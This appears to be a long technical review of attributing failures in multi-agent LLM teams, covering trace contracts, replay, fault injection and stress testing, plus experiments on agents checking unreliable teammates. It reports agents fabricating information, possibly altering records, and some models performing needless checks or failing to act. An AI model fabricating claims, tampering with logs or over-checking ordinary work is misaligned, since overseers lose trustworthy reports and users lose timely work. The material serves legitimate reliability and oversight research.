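1. All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
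2. Step by step: the model reads the log from the beginning and judges each new step, stopping at the first one it considers a mistake.
3. Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The table gives the average accuracy over the two kinds of team, with and without telling the model the correct final answer. The last column gives the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) used for the Magentic-One logs.

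| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% | none |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |

The two figures often quoted together, 53.5% accuracy for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, come from different methods. Having the model read the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent but did worse than guessing for finding the step. Zhang and colleagues think the model needs the whole conversation to compare the agents but has trouble picking out one detail from such a long text.

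Step-by-step reading has a different weakness, because every step before the decisive error is a chance for a false alarm. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps and the decisive error is at step 50, it will reach that step without a false alarm only 8% of the time (0.95⁴⁹). Binary search needs just seven decisions for a log of 128 steps, but it cannot recover from a wrong one. If each decision is right 90% of the time, all seven are right 48% of the time. In the experiment, all three methods fell to nearly 0% step accuracy on the longest logs, those with 93 to 130 steps.

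When the model first read the whole log to pick an agent and then went through that agent's steps one by one, it found the right step in 12.3% of Magentic-One runs, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone. This combined method also used the most tokens, about 149,000 per log.

The results are more useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One runs, each method attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as did the human experts. A developer who wants to know which agent to improve could therefore learn something from a hundred unreliable verdicts, but one such verdict would not be enough to explain a single failed delivery.

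### How far accuracy had moved by October 2026

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the step-finding task on Who&When with newer models and methods. The 2025 row in this table averages the earlier results with and without the correct answer.

| Method | Program-generated teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step (2026) | 32.0% | 19.0% |
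| CHIEF (2026) | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast (2026) | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The comparison over time is approximate, partly because the newer tests left out two of the generated runs. Using a newer model with the same search method noticeably improved the results, and specialised methods improved them more. CHIEF turns the log into a graph of causes and works backwards through it. ReCast, which was trained on about 2,500 runs, has another language model read the log and ranks the steps using that model's internal activity. It still picks the wrong step in two out of three Magentic-One runs. There are only 58 of these runs, so its lead over CHIEF is about five runs.

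Jin and colleagues also report much higher figures for ReCast when it was trained on other runs from the same dataset: 84% on AFTraj-2K and 91% on Who&When Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna, without that training, got 54% and 64%. Who&When Pro also seems to be easier, since random choice is right 26% of the time there and only 6% of the time on the Magentic-One logs. An organisation could hope for results like 91% only if it had many labelled failures from a team much like the one under investigation.

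Developers' claims about their own methods also need independent checking. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that its method significantly outperforms LLM-based methods on Who&When. When Jin and colleagues retrained StepFinder on their own data, it found the right step in 22.9% of the generated runs, compared with 32.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The different training data may explain part of the gap. ReCast's results also come from its own developers.

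Identifying the agent that caused a failure is still easier than identifying the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds a marked gap for every method it compares. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this is partly a matter of definition, because an agent usually acts several times in a run, so a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

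### Missing records and plausible mistakes

Some failures are impossible to attribute because the log is incomplete. The experts who labelled Who&When sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. If the log contains only the page's address and the page has since changed, nobody can tell which happened. Agents may also have altered the records, which is a problem for the investigation of 1,200 agents discussed later.

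In tests reported in *MAESTRO* (2026), 75% of failures produced a plausible but useless answer and no error message. An operator who keeps detailed logs only for runs that crash would have little evidence for tracing these failures.

Even in a complete log, the step that caused a failure may look reasonable. In the AI Village, that step was an ordinary request to look up a mailing list. The four-day search that followed was much more conspicuous, but it was a result of that request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error for this reason, and adds that one complete trace may support several explanations.

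Jin and colleagues measured how clearly a language model's internal representations separate decisive steps from all other steps. Their score is near 1 when the two groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap. The best standard representation scored 0.17 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.03 on the generated ones. Training raised these scores to 0.59 and 0.29, so there is some difference to detect, but a model that simply reads the log may have little information for identifying the decisive steps.

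### When no single step was decisive

Some failures can't be traced to a single agent or step. Kozobarich describes agents in the Village planning a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes they had added time capsules, environmental sensors, a dashboard and a schedule across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the one before, but there were too many of them and the project collapsed. Yet the guidelines for Who&When instructed annotators to choose one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, and the all-at-once method gave GPT-4o the same instruction. Investigators should be free to report that no single step was to blame.

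The definition of a decisive error has difficulties of its own. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the run that results from replacing the action at step *t* with a correct one. Then

step *t* is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

The definition is counterfactual, so it depends heavily on what happens after step *t* in a run that never took place. Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps unchanged and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, even if the team later repaired it, because every step after it is now assumed to be correct. Jin and colleagues have the team run again from the corrected step, so later agents can still make mistakes. This is closer to what people usually mean by a cause, but the outcome can vary by chance from one rerun to the next.

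Suppose a team of agents succeeds on 40% of its attempts at some task. If an investigator takes a failed attempt, replaces a harmless step with an equally good one and runs the rest once, there is a 40% chance that the team will succeed and the harmless step will seem to have caused the failure. To avoid this mistake, the investigator has to run both versions many times. Detecting that a correction to one step raises the success rate from 40% to 70% would take about 40 runs of each version by the usual statistical standards. Rerunning is harder when agents send emails or edit shared files, because someone has to restore everything to its earlier state before each run.

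Even with unlimited reruns, the definition gives odd results when several agents contribute to a failure. If three checkers vote and all are wrong, correcting any one of them still leaves a two-to-one majority for the wrong answer, so none made a decisive error. In the case of the two hospitals whose agents each ordered 80 units from a stock of 100, a smaller order by either agent would have prevented the problem. Both orders were therefore decisive, and the rule attributes the failure to whichever agent ordered first. If they ordered at the same moment, the rule does not apply, because the definition assumes that agents take turns.

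These problems affect the accuracy figures too. Annotators labelled Who&When by reading and discussing the logs, without reruns. When several agents had made mistakes, they were told to choose the agent with the most serious mistake, whereas the definition picks the agent with the earliest decisive mistake. A model that applied the definition correctly could therefore be marked wrong. Creating failures whose cause is known is one way to avoid uncertain labels. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained on runs that were labelled by replaying them with corrections or by planting errors. It found the right step in 37.3% of the generated runs in Who&When and 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs, so training on failures with known causes did not make it reliable on failures that arose by themselves.

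The earliest decisive error is also not always the best place to intervene. In the AI Village, the rule would probably blame o3 for inventing the list. But AI Digest observes that o3 often made things up and that the other agents tended to believe it and store its claims in memory. Stopping o3 from inventing things might have required a different model. Requiring every agent to open a file before telling others that it contains contacts would have been easier, and a program can check a log for violations of that requirement without determining which agent caused the failure.

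## Checking traces against rules and searching for conditions that break them

A program can check every run of an agent team against a rule such as "open a file before telling others what it contains", whether or not the run ended badly. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) base their method on such rules in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*. They call each rule a **contract**, meaning a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false. They also search for small disturbances that make a team break its contracts. They describe the design in detail but report no experiments, so any evidence that it would work must come from other studies.

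### Step contracts and trace contracts

Suppose an aid organisation uses three agents to restock a warehouse. An intake agent reads requests from field offices, a stock agent looks up quantities in a database, and an ordering agent buys what is missing.

The framework records each run as a **Message-Action Trace**. Much like the log in the previous section, the trace records the agent, its action and the result for every step. It also includes the agent's role, a filtered summary of the system's state, and provenance links, which connect a claim to the document, tool result or memory entry behind it. Each step also has a list of the contracts that apply to it and a verdict, which records any contracts the step broke, how serious this was, and how the system responded.

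A **step contract** needs only the record of one step. For the warehouse, it might require every order to name an item, a quantity and a destination. A **trace contract** needs the run so far, or the whole run. "No order without a successful stock check for the same item in the previous five steps" is a trace contract, because the record of the order does not show what came before it. A run τ fails if it breaks at least one trace contract *I*ₖ:

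Fail(τ) = 1 if *I*ₖ(τ) = 0 for some *k*, and 0 otherwise.

Under this definition, a run can break a step contract without counting as a failure, so any serious requirement has to be included in the trace contracts too.

One suggested contract checks progress. A program adds up the unfinished subtasks, pending approvals and active retries, and the total must fall at least once in every window of, say, 20 steps unless the run ends. This catches a team that is stuck but can miss one that is looping. If each loop opens a subtask and closes it again, the total goes from 3 to 4 and back to 3, so the team never breaks the contract. Requiring a new lowest total in each window would catch the loop, but it would also flag a team that had found more work that needed doing.

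### Locating the first violation

After each step, the program checks the trace contracts against the run so far. The first violating step is the earliest one where any contract is false. Checking simple contracts doesn't require a language model to read the log, so it is much more reliable than asking one to find the decisive error.

However, the step that first breaks a rule may come after the step where the error began. If the stock agent misreads a quantity at step 3 and the ordering agent buys too much at step 6, a limit on order size is first broken at step 6. The progress contract is always broken late, so a team that gets stuck at step 30 breaks it only around step 50. An investigator still has to read backwards from the violation, though the provenance links help.

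Some contracts can also prevent the damage. In the framework, every proposed external action goes through a mediator, which allows, changes or blocks it. The mediator could turn an unusually large order into a request for human approval.

### Replaying a run when models are random

After a failure, developers want to repeat the run with one thing changed. To do this, Paduraru and colleagues store the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), tool results, retrieved documents and any injected faults. This is not enough for a model that runs on a company's servers, because its output varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The variation arises because the rounding in the model's calculations depends on how many requests the server handles together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore recommends also saving the model's output and reporting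 how often a replay matches the original.

Saved tool results make it possible to replay an agent's run after outside services have changed, but only while the agent makes the same requests. A new request has no saved result, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises developers to decide beforehand what should happen in that case. For agent teams, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) adds that the record must include scheduling decisions and that the replay program must check that each request matches the original before returning the saved result.

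A replay that takes everything from the record can only repeat the old outcome. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) avoids this with "cut-point replay", which runs chosen steps live with new code and takes the others from the record. In one of its six test incidents, an agent was asked to trade about $1,000 of shares but misread this as 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay feeds the agent's original mistake to the repaired trading tool, and the test passes if the tool refuses the trade. In all six incidents, the tests failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one.

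Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests detected 51 of them, including every change that let the original unsafe action through. Each test covers only the input recorded in one incident, and 110 of the changes made no difference to how the tool handled that input, so they were undetectable with these recordings. The six incidents also used simulated models, so they don't show how well the method works with a real model, whose behavior varies.

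Replaying a saved run can fail to reproduce it even when no model is called. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the saved code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the 26 additional runs had previously differed only in printed output. Counting only database changes and test results, the two setups differed by four runs, with one case unclear.

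Replay is therefore good for testing a repaired tool or a new contract. It can't show how a model will respond to new instructions, because the saved replies were responses to the old ones. To test new instructions, developers have to run the model again more than once.

### Searching for a small disturbance

The stress test in the framework looks for the cheapest disturbance that makes the team fail:

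δ* = the δ with the lowest cost for which Fail(τ(*x*, δ, Π)) = 1.

Here *x* is the task, δ is the disturbance and Π is the mediator's policy. A disturbance can change the request, an outside service, a retrieved document or the shared memory, and testers can combine several in one run. Its cost is

cost(δ) = *c*₁ × (tokens changed) + *c*₂ × (faults switched on) + *c*₃ × (size of the change to a response).

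Testers choose how much weight each disturbance gets and limit the weighted total, which keeps the disturbances small and plausible. They can pick disturbances at random, build on the combinations that came closest to causing a failure, or train another program to choose the next disturbance based on the results so far.

For the warehouse, suppose the testers check the contract that requires a recent successful stock check before each order. They measure a disturbance's size as one point per ten changed tokens, two per fault and one per altered field, with a limit of five points. Because runs take time and money, they limit themselves to ten. They do two runs without any disturbance and try each of four disturbances once. With the last four runs, they repeat the smallest disturbance that caused a failure three times, and the only smaller disturbance once. The results below are invented.

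| Disturbance | Cost | Runs | Contract broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ten tokens of the request reworded | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stock database times out | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Quantity missing from the database's reply | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| False 20-token note in shared memory that stock has been checked | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The easiest known way to break the contract is the timeout. In the failed runs, the stock agent reports that it cannot reach the database but that blankets were low yesterday, and the ordering agent buys blankets. This order is the first step that violates the contract. The developers can have the mediator block any order made without a successful check, then replay the saved runs to confirm that it blocks these orders.

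The search may still have missed a milder disturbance that breaks the contract. If the reworded request breaks the contract in 20% of runs, two runs will both pass 64% of the time. The testers also had no runs left to test pairs of disturbances.

The formula assumes that a disturbance always has the same result, although a random model may break the contract in one run and keep it in the next. In the version with a trained search program, Paduraru and colleagues subtract points for disturbances whose results vary between replays. This gives developers failures they can reproduce, but the search also tends to avoid faults that break a contract only one time in ten, which would still matter to the warehouse.

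### How many runs are enough

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, the probability that ten runs will all miss it is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. Testers need 149 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it once or more, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3.

| Failure rate | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
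|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Giving 149 runs to each of the five conditions in the warehouse example would take 745 runs, or 1,639 with the six pairs of disturbances included. Even then, the results would apply to only one task. Repeating a request for blankets provides little evidence about how the system would handle a request for medicines.

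Stress testing lets testers observe rare failures in fewer runs. Suppose the database times out in 1% of ordinary runs, and the team breaks the contract in 75% of those. Testers would need 398 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing this failure, but only three if they caused the timeout in every run. To judge how much the failure matters, they would still need to know how often timeouts occur in ordinary use. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) addresses this by matching its injected faults to incidents found in 1,774 software repositories for MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools.

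Repeated runs can also make a system look more reliable than it is. One measure in the framework, Success@k, counts a task as solved if any of *k* runs succeeds. A team that succeeds half the time scores 97% with five runs. The measure is reasonable if someone can compare five drafts and choose the best, but misleading for a team that places a single order.

### Ordinary software and agent teams under faults

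Engineers have long tested distributed software by breaking parts of it on purpose. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes chaos engineering as forming a hypothesis about how a system will cope with a fault, causing the fault in the live system and observing the result. Netflix's ChaosMonkey, for example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones automatically.

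A missing server is fairly easy to notice, and ordinary networks use checksums and timers to detect many damaged or late messages. But a message between language agents can arrive on time and in the right format and still lack the information the next agent needs. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 29,000 runs of agent teams, most with an injected communication fault. Among the failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The figure was 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message, and zero when the final handover of evidence was lost or missed its deadline.

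The framework's containment contract for such cases requires the team to notice a fault within a set number of steps and respond within a further number, for instance by retrying or asking a person. The results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that teams would often break this contract when content is missing, because they would not notice the fault. However, some of the failures depend on how failure is defined. In one run, the team's answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because three required evidence fields had disappeared and the checking agent had accepted the message without them.

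Teams with a second path for the evidence succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for teams arranged in a single chain. The experiment favoured the second path, which carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. It still shows that redundancy helps only when the same fault can't reach both copies. In a matched comparison, changing to the two-path layout fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while replacing the language model fixed at most 4.5%.

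Random variation makes the effect of a fault harder to measure in multi-agent systems than in ordinary software. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs must account for much of the average. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the delay cascading through later steps. But a one-second pause does not change the text of any message, and some of the difference may come from ordinary variation in the length of ChatDev's conversations.

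*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the combined method of contracts and a search for violations. The program uses an LLM to extract rules from an agent team's source code. It then varies the models, their temperature and sometimes the order in which the agents speak, and favours changes that produce new behaviour. Two LLM agents check the logs for broken rules. The program found 56 previously unknown failures in 16 open-source applications. In a team that makes short videos, the settings barred agents from speaking twice in a row, so the agent that finished the video could not then end the run, and the team looped. Human reviewers found errors in only 3 of the 64 parts of the extracted rules. The applications had only 80 to 550 lines of code, so the rules for a large business system would probably be harder to extract.

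### What contracts can and cannot express

Contracts are best at describing what a run must look like. Even a team that keeps all of them can do something foolish.

| Kind of contract | Warehouse example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every order names an item, quantity and destination | The destination is the wrong town |
| Permission | Only the ordering agent may buy, up to 500 units | It buys 500 units that nobody needs |
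| Termination | The run ends within 40 steps | It ends early with a useless answer |
| Evidence | Every claim about stock has a source that supports it | The database is out of date |

The evidence contract is the hardest to check, because a program can easily confirm that a claim links to a source but not that the source supports it. For the second check, Paduraru and colleagues allow exact matching where possible, or an LLM as judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of well-supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag 64% of reports that contain 20 claims, all well supported. The framework therefore also measures the share of claims that are unsupported and that later steps rely on. The invented mailing list in the AI Village would have counted under this measure once another agent acted on it.

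Contracts of this kind cannot show whether a plan was wise. Sending blankets might be a mistake if the families need clean water first, even if every agent had permission, checked the stock and cited its sources. Someone could write "meet the most urgent need first" as a contract, but checking it would require the same judgement as making the plan. Paduraru and colleagues therefore count contract failures and task failures separately.

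When a system has several owners, even a simple contract may be impossible to check. The contract "total orders must not exceed the stock" would have caught the two hospitals' conflicting orders, but neither hospital had both traces. Even when one organisation controls the system, contracts may be missing. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed four engineering fields, including power systems and robotics, and found limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring in all of them.

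### Open standards for traces

Checking one contract across several systems is much easier if their traces use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is developing common names for what AI agents do. It represents a run as a set of "spans", each covering one operation, such as starting an agent, making a plan or using a tool.

These names are not yet final, as OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have the status "Development". In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. Wang, who writes for TrueFoundry, a company whose products export such traces, advises organisations to adopt the conventions but track which version they use.

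Renaming a field can disable a contract without anyone noticing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". If a contract forbids sending data to a certain provider and the checking program still looks for the old field, the program will find no forbidden calls and pass every run. It should therefore report an error when a field it needs is missing.

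The conventions also make recording the text of prompts and replies optional, because that text often contains personal or business data. Without the text, a trace of the warehouse team could show that the stock agent used the database before the order, but not whether the agent passed on the quantity it found there.

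## Putting an unreliable agent into a team

Teammates can protect against an unreliable agent by checking its work. Checks catch errors, but they take time and money, and an agent that keeps checking may never act. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied how language models handle this choice by putting one agent with a controlled error record into a team of four and counting how often the others paid to check.

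### A game in which checking costs a coin

The four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to leave a simulated escape room. Each has one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other puzzles, an agent sees who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round it can pass, pay one coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a complete password. The right password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and keeps its unspent coins if it escapes.

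The same language model plays A, B and C. A script plays D, so Chen could choose the games in which D's answer was wrong. Nobody tells the other agents about an error. They can suspect an error only when a volunteer dies or when different agents endorse different answers to the same puzzle.

Chen tested six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agents carried a summary of earlier games into each new one, and Chen measured trust as how much less they checked than the same model did without that memory. This baseline accounts for some models being more cautious than others. Without memory, three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash together made 6.2 checks per game, and three copies of GPT-5.4-mini made 1.9.

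Other researchers measure trust with questionnaires or with games in which players hand each other money. According to *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), social scientists disagree about how well such measures match each other. A model that trusts its teammates by Chen's measure may not trust them by another.

### How trust formed, broke and recovered

The table shows the total number of checks A, B and C made per game, and the share of those checks that were on D's puzzle. In the "wrong once" columns, D made its only mistake in the first of 11 games.

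| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong once | Share at D, no memory | Share at D, D wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

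When D was always right, the four more capable models reduced their checking by 58% to 85%, mostly within a few games. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking by 41%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about as much as before.

A mistake in the first game comes before trust has formed, so to test what happens when a trusted teammate fails, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail in two. Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game in this series, compared with 1.3 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2. Trust recovered more slowly than it had formed. Checking declined as D continued to answer correctly after the failures, but when the series ended most models were still checking D more than they checked a reliable teammate.

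The timing of failures affected whom the agents checked. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but only 24% when D failed in games one and five. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen concludes that clustered failures sustain suspicion for longer, but the total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the agents redirected their checking more than they increased it. A good record before the failures had no consistent effect. In the last three games it left Opus less suspicious of D and GPT-5.1 more suspicious.

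Chen also reports that suspicion can spread to reliable teammates. After one failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, whereas Opus and Sonnet kept checking the whole team. One unreliable agent could therefore increase checking throughout a system. We can roughly estimate this effect by multiplying the number of checks by the share not aimed at D. For Opus, checks on reliable teammates rose from about 1.2 per game to 1.6 after one early failure and to 1.8 when two failures interrupted a good record, but fell to 1.1 when D failed in the first two games. For Sonnet, they hardly rose in any of these series, so the evidence that suspicion spreads comes mainly from one model.

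Checking everyone after a single failure may also be sensible. A volunteer's death shows that some part of the password was wrong, but not which part. A second failure makes it easier to see that D is the problem.

### The case against compulsory checking

An agent's score was the number of coins it kept. GPT-5.1 scored highest in all six scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowest, but the ranking of the models in between changed with D's reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second when D was always right, with 3.79 coins per agent per game, and fifth when D failed in the first two games, with 1.92. Between the same two scenarios, Sonnet rose from fifth (3.08) to second (2.71). Chen infers that no single trust policy is best and that organisations should match models to the failures they expect.

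Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly because it rarely acted. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered, and its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Chen uses this result to argue that "mandated maximal checking is not a safety policy". Chen expects that a regulator who required agents to check one another as much as possible would make the system less safe when delay is harmful, as with a deadline or an escalating incident.

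The experiment supports this less directly than it seems to, because it didn't force any model to check. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked constantly on its own, and it may also have hesitated for other reasons. A direct test would force GPT-5.1 to check everything and see whether its score fell. Trust and success are also only weakly related. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust, yet with a reliable D it scored 3.44, more than either Claude model, because it checked little from the start.

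The rules of the game also favour action. An agent that checks cannot volunteer in the same round. A wrong password kills one agent, but so does a round without a volunteer, so a lone volunteer who guesses never raises the expected number of deaths in that round. The game includes no situation in which waiting would be safer for the whole team, though many real decisions involve one.

### When a check pays for itself

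Suppose an agent's work is wrong with probability *p*, a check catches an error with probability *d*, an undetected error costs *L*, and the check costs *c*, including any delay. The check pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose a wrong order by the aid warehouse's ordering agent costs $2,000, and a check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. The break-even error rate is 20 / (0.8 × 2,000) = 1.25%. If the agent gets 2% of orders wrong, each check prevents an expected loss of $32 and is worth its cost. If it gets 0.5% wrong, the expected loss prevented is only $8, less than the check costs. If the check also delays the order by an hour, at a cost of another $30, the break-even rate rises to about 3.1%, and checking the agent with the 2% error rate is no longer worthwhile.

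Repeated checks lose value quickly. At the 2% error rate, an order that has passed one check has only a 0.41% chance of being wrong. A second, independent check would prevent an expected loss of about $6.50 but still cost $20. If the two checkers make correlated errors, the second check would prevent even less.

The formula assumes that the team would act on the result of the check. If the team would send the order whatever the result, the check is worth nothing. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether seven models account for this. They wrote 324 scenarios with stated probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the choice with the lowest expected cost at every stage. In one scenario, a check cost 0.30 and reduced later expected losses by 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. In the 32 scenarios where an initial check was not worth its cost, Claude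 Sonnet 5 bought one 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Across all the models, 61 of 108 needless checks could not have improved any later decision.

Some models also skipped checks they should have made, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 scenarios. But GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at every stage in 314 of the 324, so not every language model checks excessively.

A check can be worth more than the formula suggests if it helps the team learn whom to rely on later. In one scenario, Chu and Huang had an agent choose between reserving the routes of two advisers and relying on one adviser alone. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first, 1.837 compared with 1.860. But relying on one showed whether that adviser had been right, which reduced the expected total cost over three stages from 9.282 to 8.681. It may therefore be worth checking a new agent even when the check is not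 justified by the current order alone.

A team can also make its checks conditional. Zhou and colleagues compared a program that refetched evidence only when the evidence failed a test with one that always refetched it. In runs without a fault, the conditional version made 13% to 15% fewer web requests and succeeded just as often. Both versions fetched fresh evidence when a fault made it necessary.

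### When nobody can undo the error

Now suppose an undetected error costs $2 million because nobody can reverse it. With the other figures unchanged and no cost of delay, the break-even error rate falls to 0.00125%. If the checks are independent, even a fifth is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $52, while a sixth would prevent only about $10. Chen's argument fails here, because heavy compulsory checking is the right policy when errors are this expensive and the team can wait. Chu and Huang similarly argue that even a reliable agent's work may deserve a check when errors are severe.

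A good record is also a weak reason to relax such checks. Being 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1.25% requires seeing 239 correct orders in a row, and a rate below 0.00125% requires about 240,000. The models in Chen's game relaxed their checks after a handful of games. D did deserve this, but the models could not have known that from so short a record.

However, delay can be just as irreversible as error. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of dying if a medicine arrives an hour late and a 50% chance if the wrong medicine arrives. A check takes an hour and catches 80% of errors. If 2% of orders are wrong, checking 1,000 orders prevents 8 deaths, but the delay causes 10. If 5% are wrong, checking prevents 20 deaths and the delay still causes 10. Even when errors are irreversible, whether to check depends on how the harm it prevents compares with the harm from waiting.

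More checks may also fail to make an action safe enough. If every checker misses the same tenth of errors, no number of checks can bring a 2% error rate below 0.2%. With $2 million at stake, that leaves an expected loss of $4,000 per order. The money for more checks might be better spent on making the error reversible, for instance by sending a small first shipment or agreeing on a cancellation period with the supplier.

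Chen's argument is therefore a good one against requiring the same checks on everything, but it is weak against requiring a check before a particular irreversible action, unless waiting would do comparable harm.

### How the structure of a team affects errors

A checker can do little without a second answer or the original evidence, and whether it has either depends on how the team is organised. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six teams built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent faulty by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or by inserting mistakes into its messages. Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where some agents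 work under another.

The researchers think hierarchical teams did best because the agent at the top saw several answers to the same sub-task. Only two teams represented each structure, which weakens the comparison. In addition, one linear team and one flat team did only coding, the task in which mistakes did the most damage.

Their results show that checks can work. In a linear coding team, the faulty agent reduced the share of problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. The researchers then told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. The share rose to 75.0%, recovering 96% of the loss. Without these checks, agents in all six teams could accept code that still contained a bug if the faulty agent commented that it had fixed the bug.

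Later work did not confirm the advantage of hierarchy. In the message-fault tests by Zhou and colleagues, hierarchical teams completed only 3.2% of tasks, about the same as single chains. Their supervisor received the evidence by one route, while the far more successful teams had a second route and no hierarchy. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents in a tree usually work on different sub-tasks, so they provide no redundancy. The three independent checkers in the earlier voting example, each right 90% of the time, reached 97.2% by majority vote. If each did a different part of a task and the team needed all three parts, the result would be right only 72.9% of the time. A diagram of who reports to whom would not distinguish between these two arrangements.

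More communication can also spread an error. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in teams of different shapes and counted how many agents ended up relying on it. The claim reached every agent in teams with a central hub, 98% of agents where everyone could talk to everyone, and 92% in chains. In their model, if each message from an agent that believes the claim persuades the recipient with probability β, then *k* such messages persuade it with probability

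1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

When every agent could talk to every other agent, the best fit for β was 0.37, meaning that one message had a 37% chance of persuading an agent and four had an 84% chance. But an agent that hears the same claim from four teammates has learned little if all four got it from the same source.

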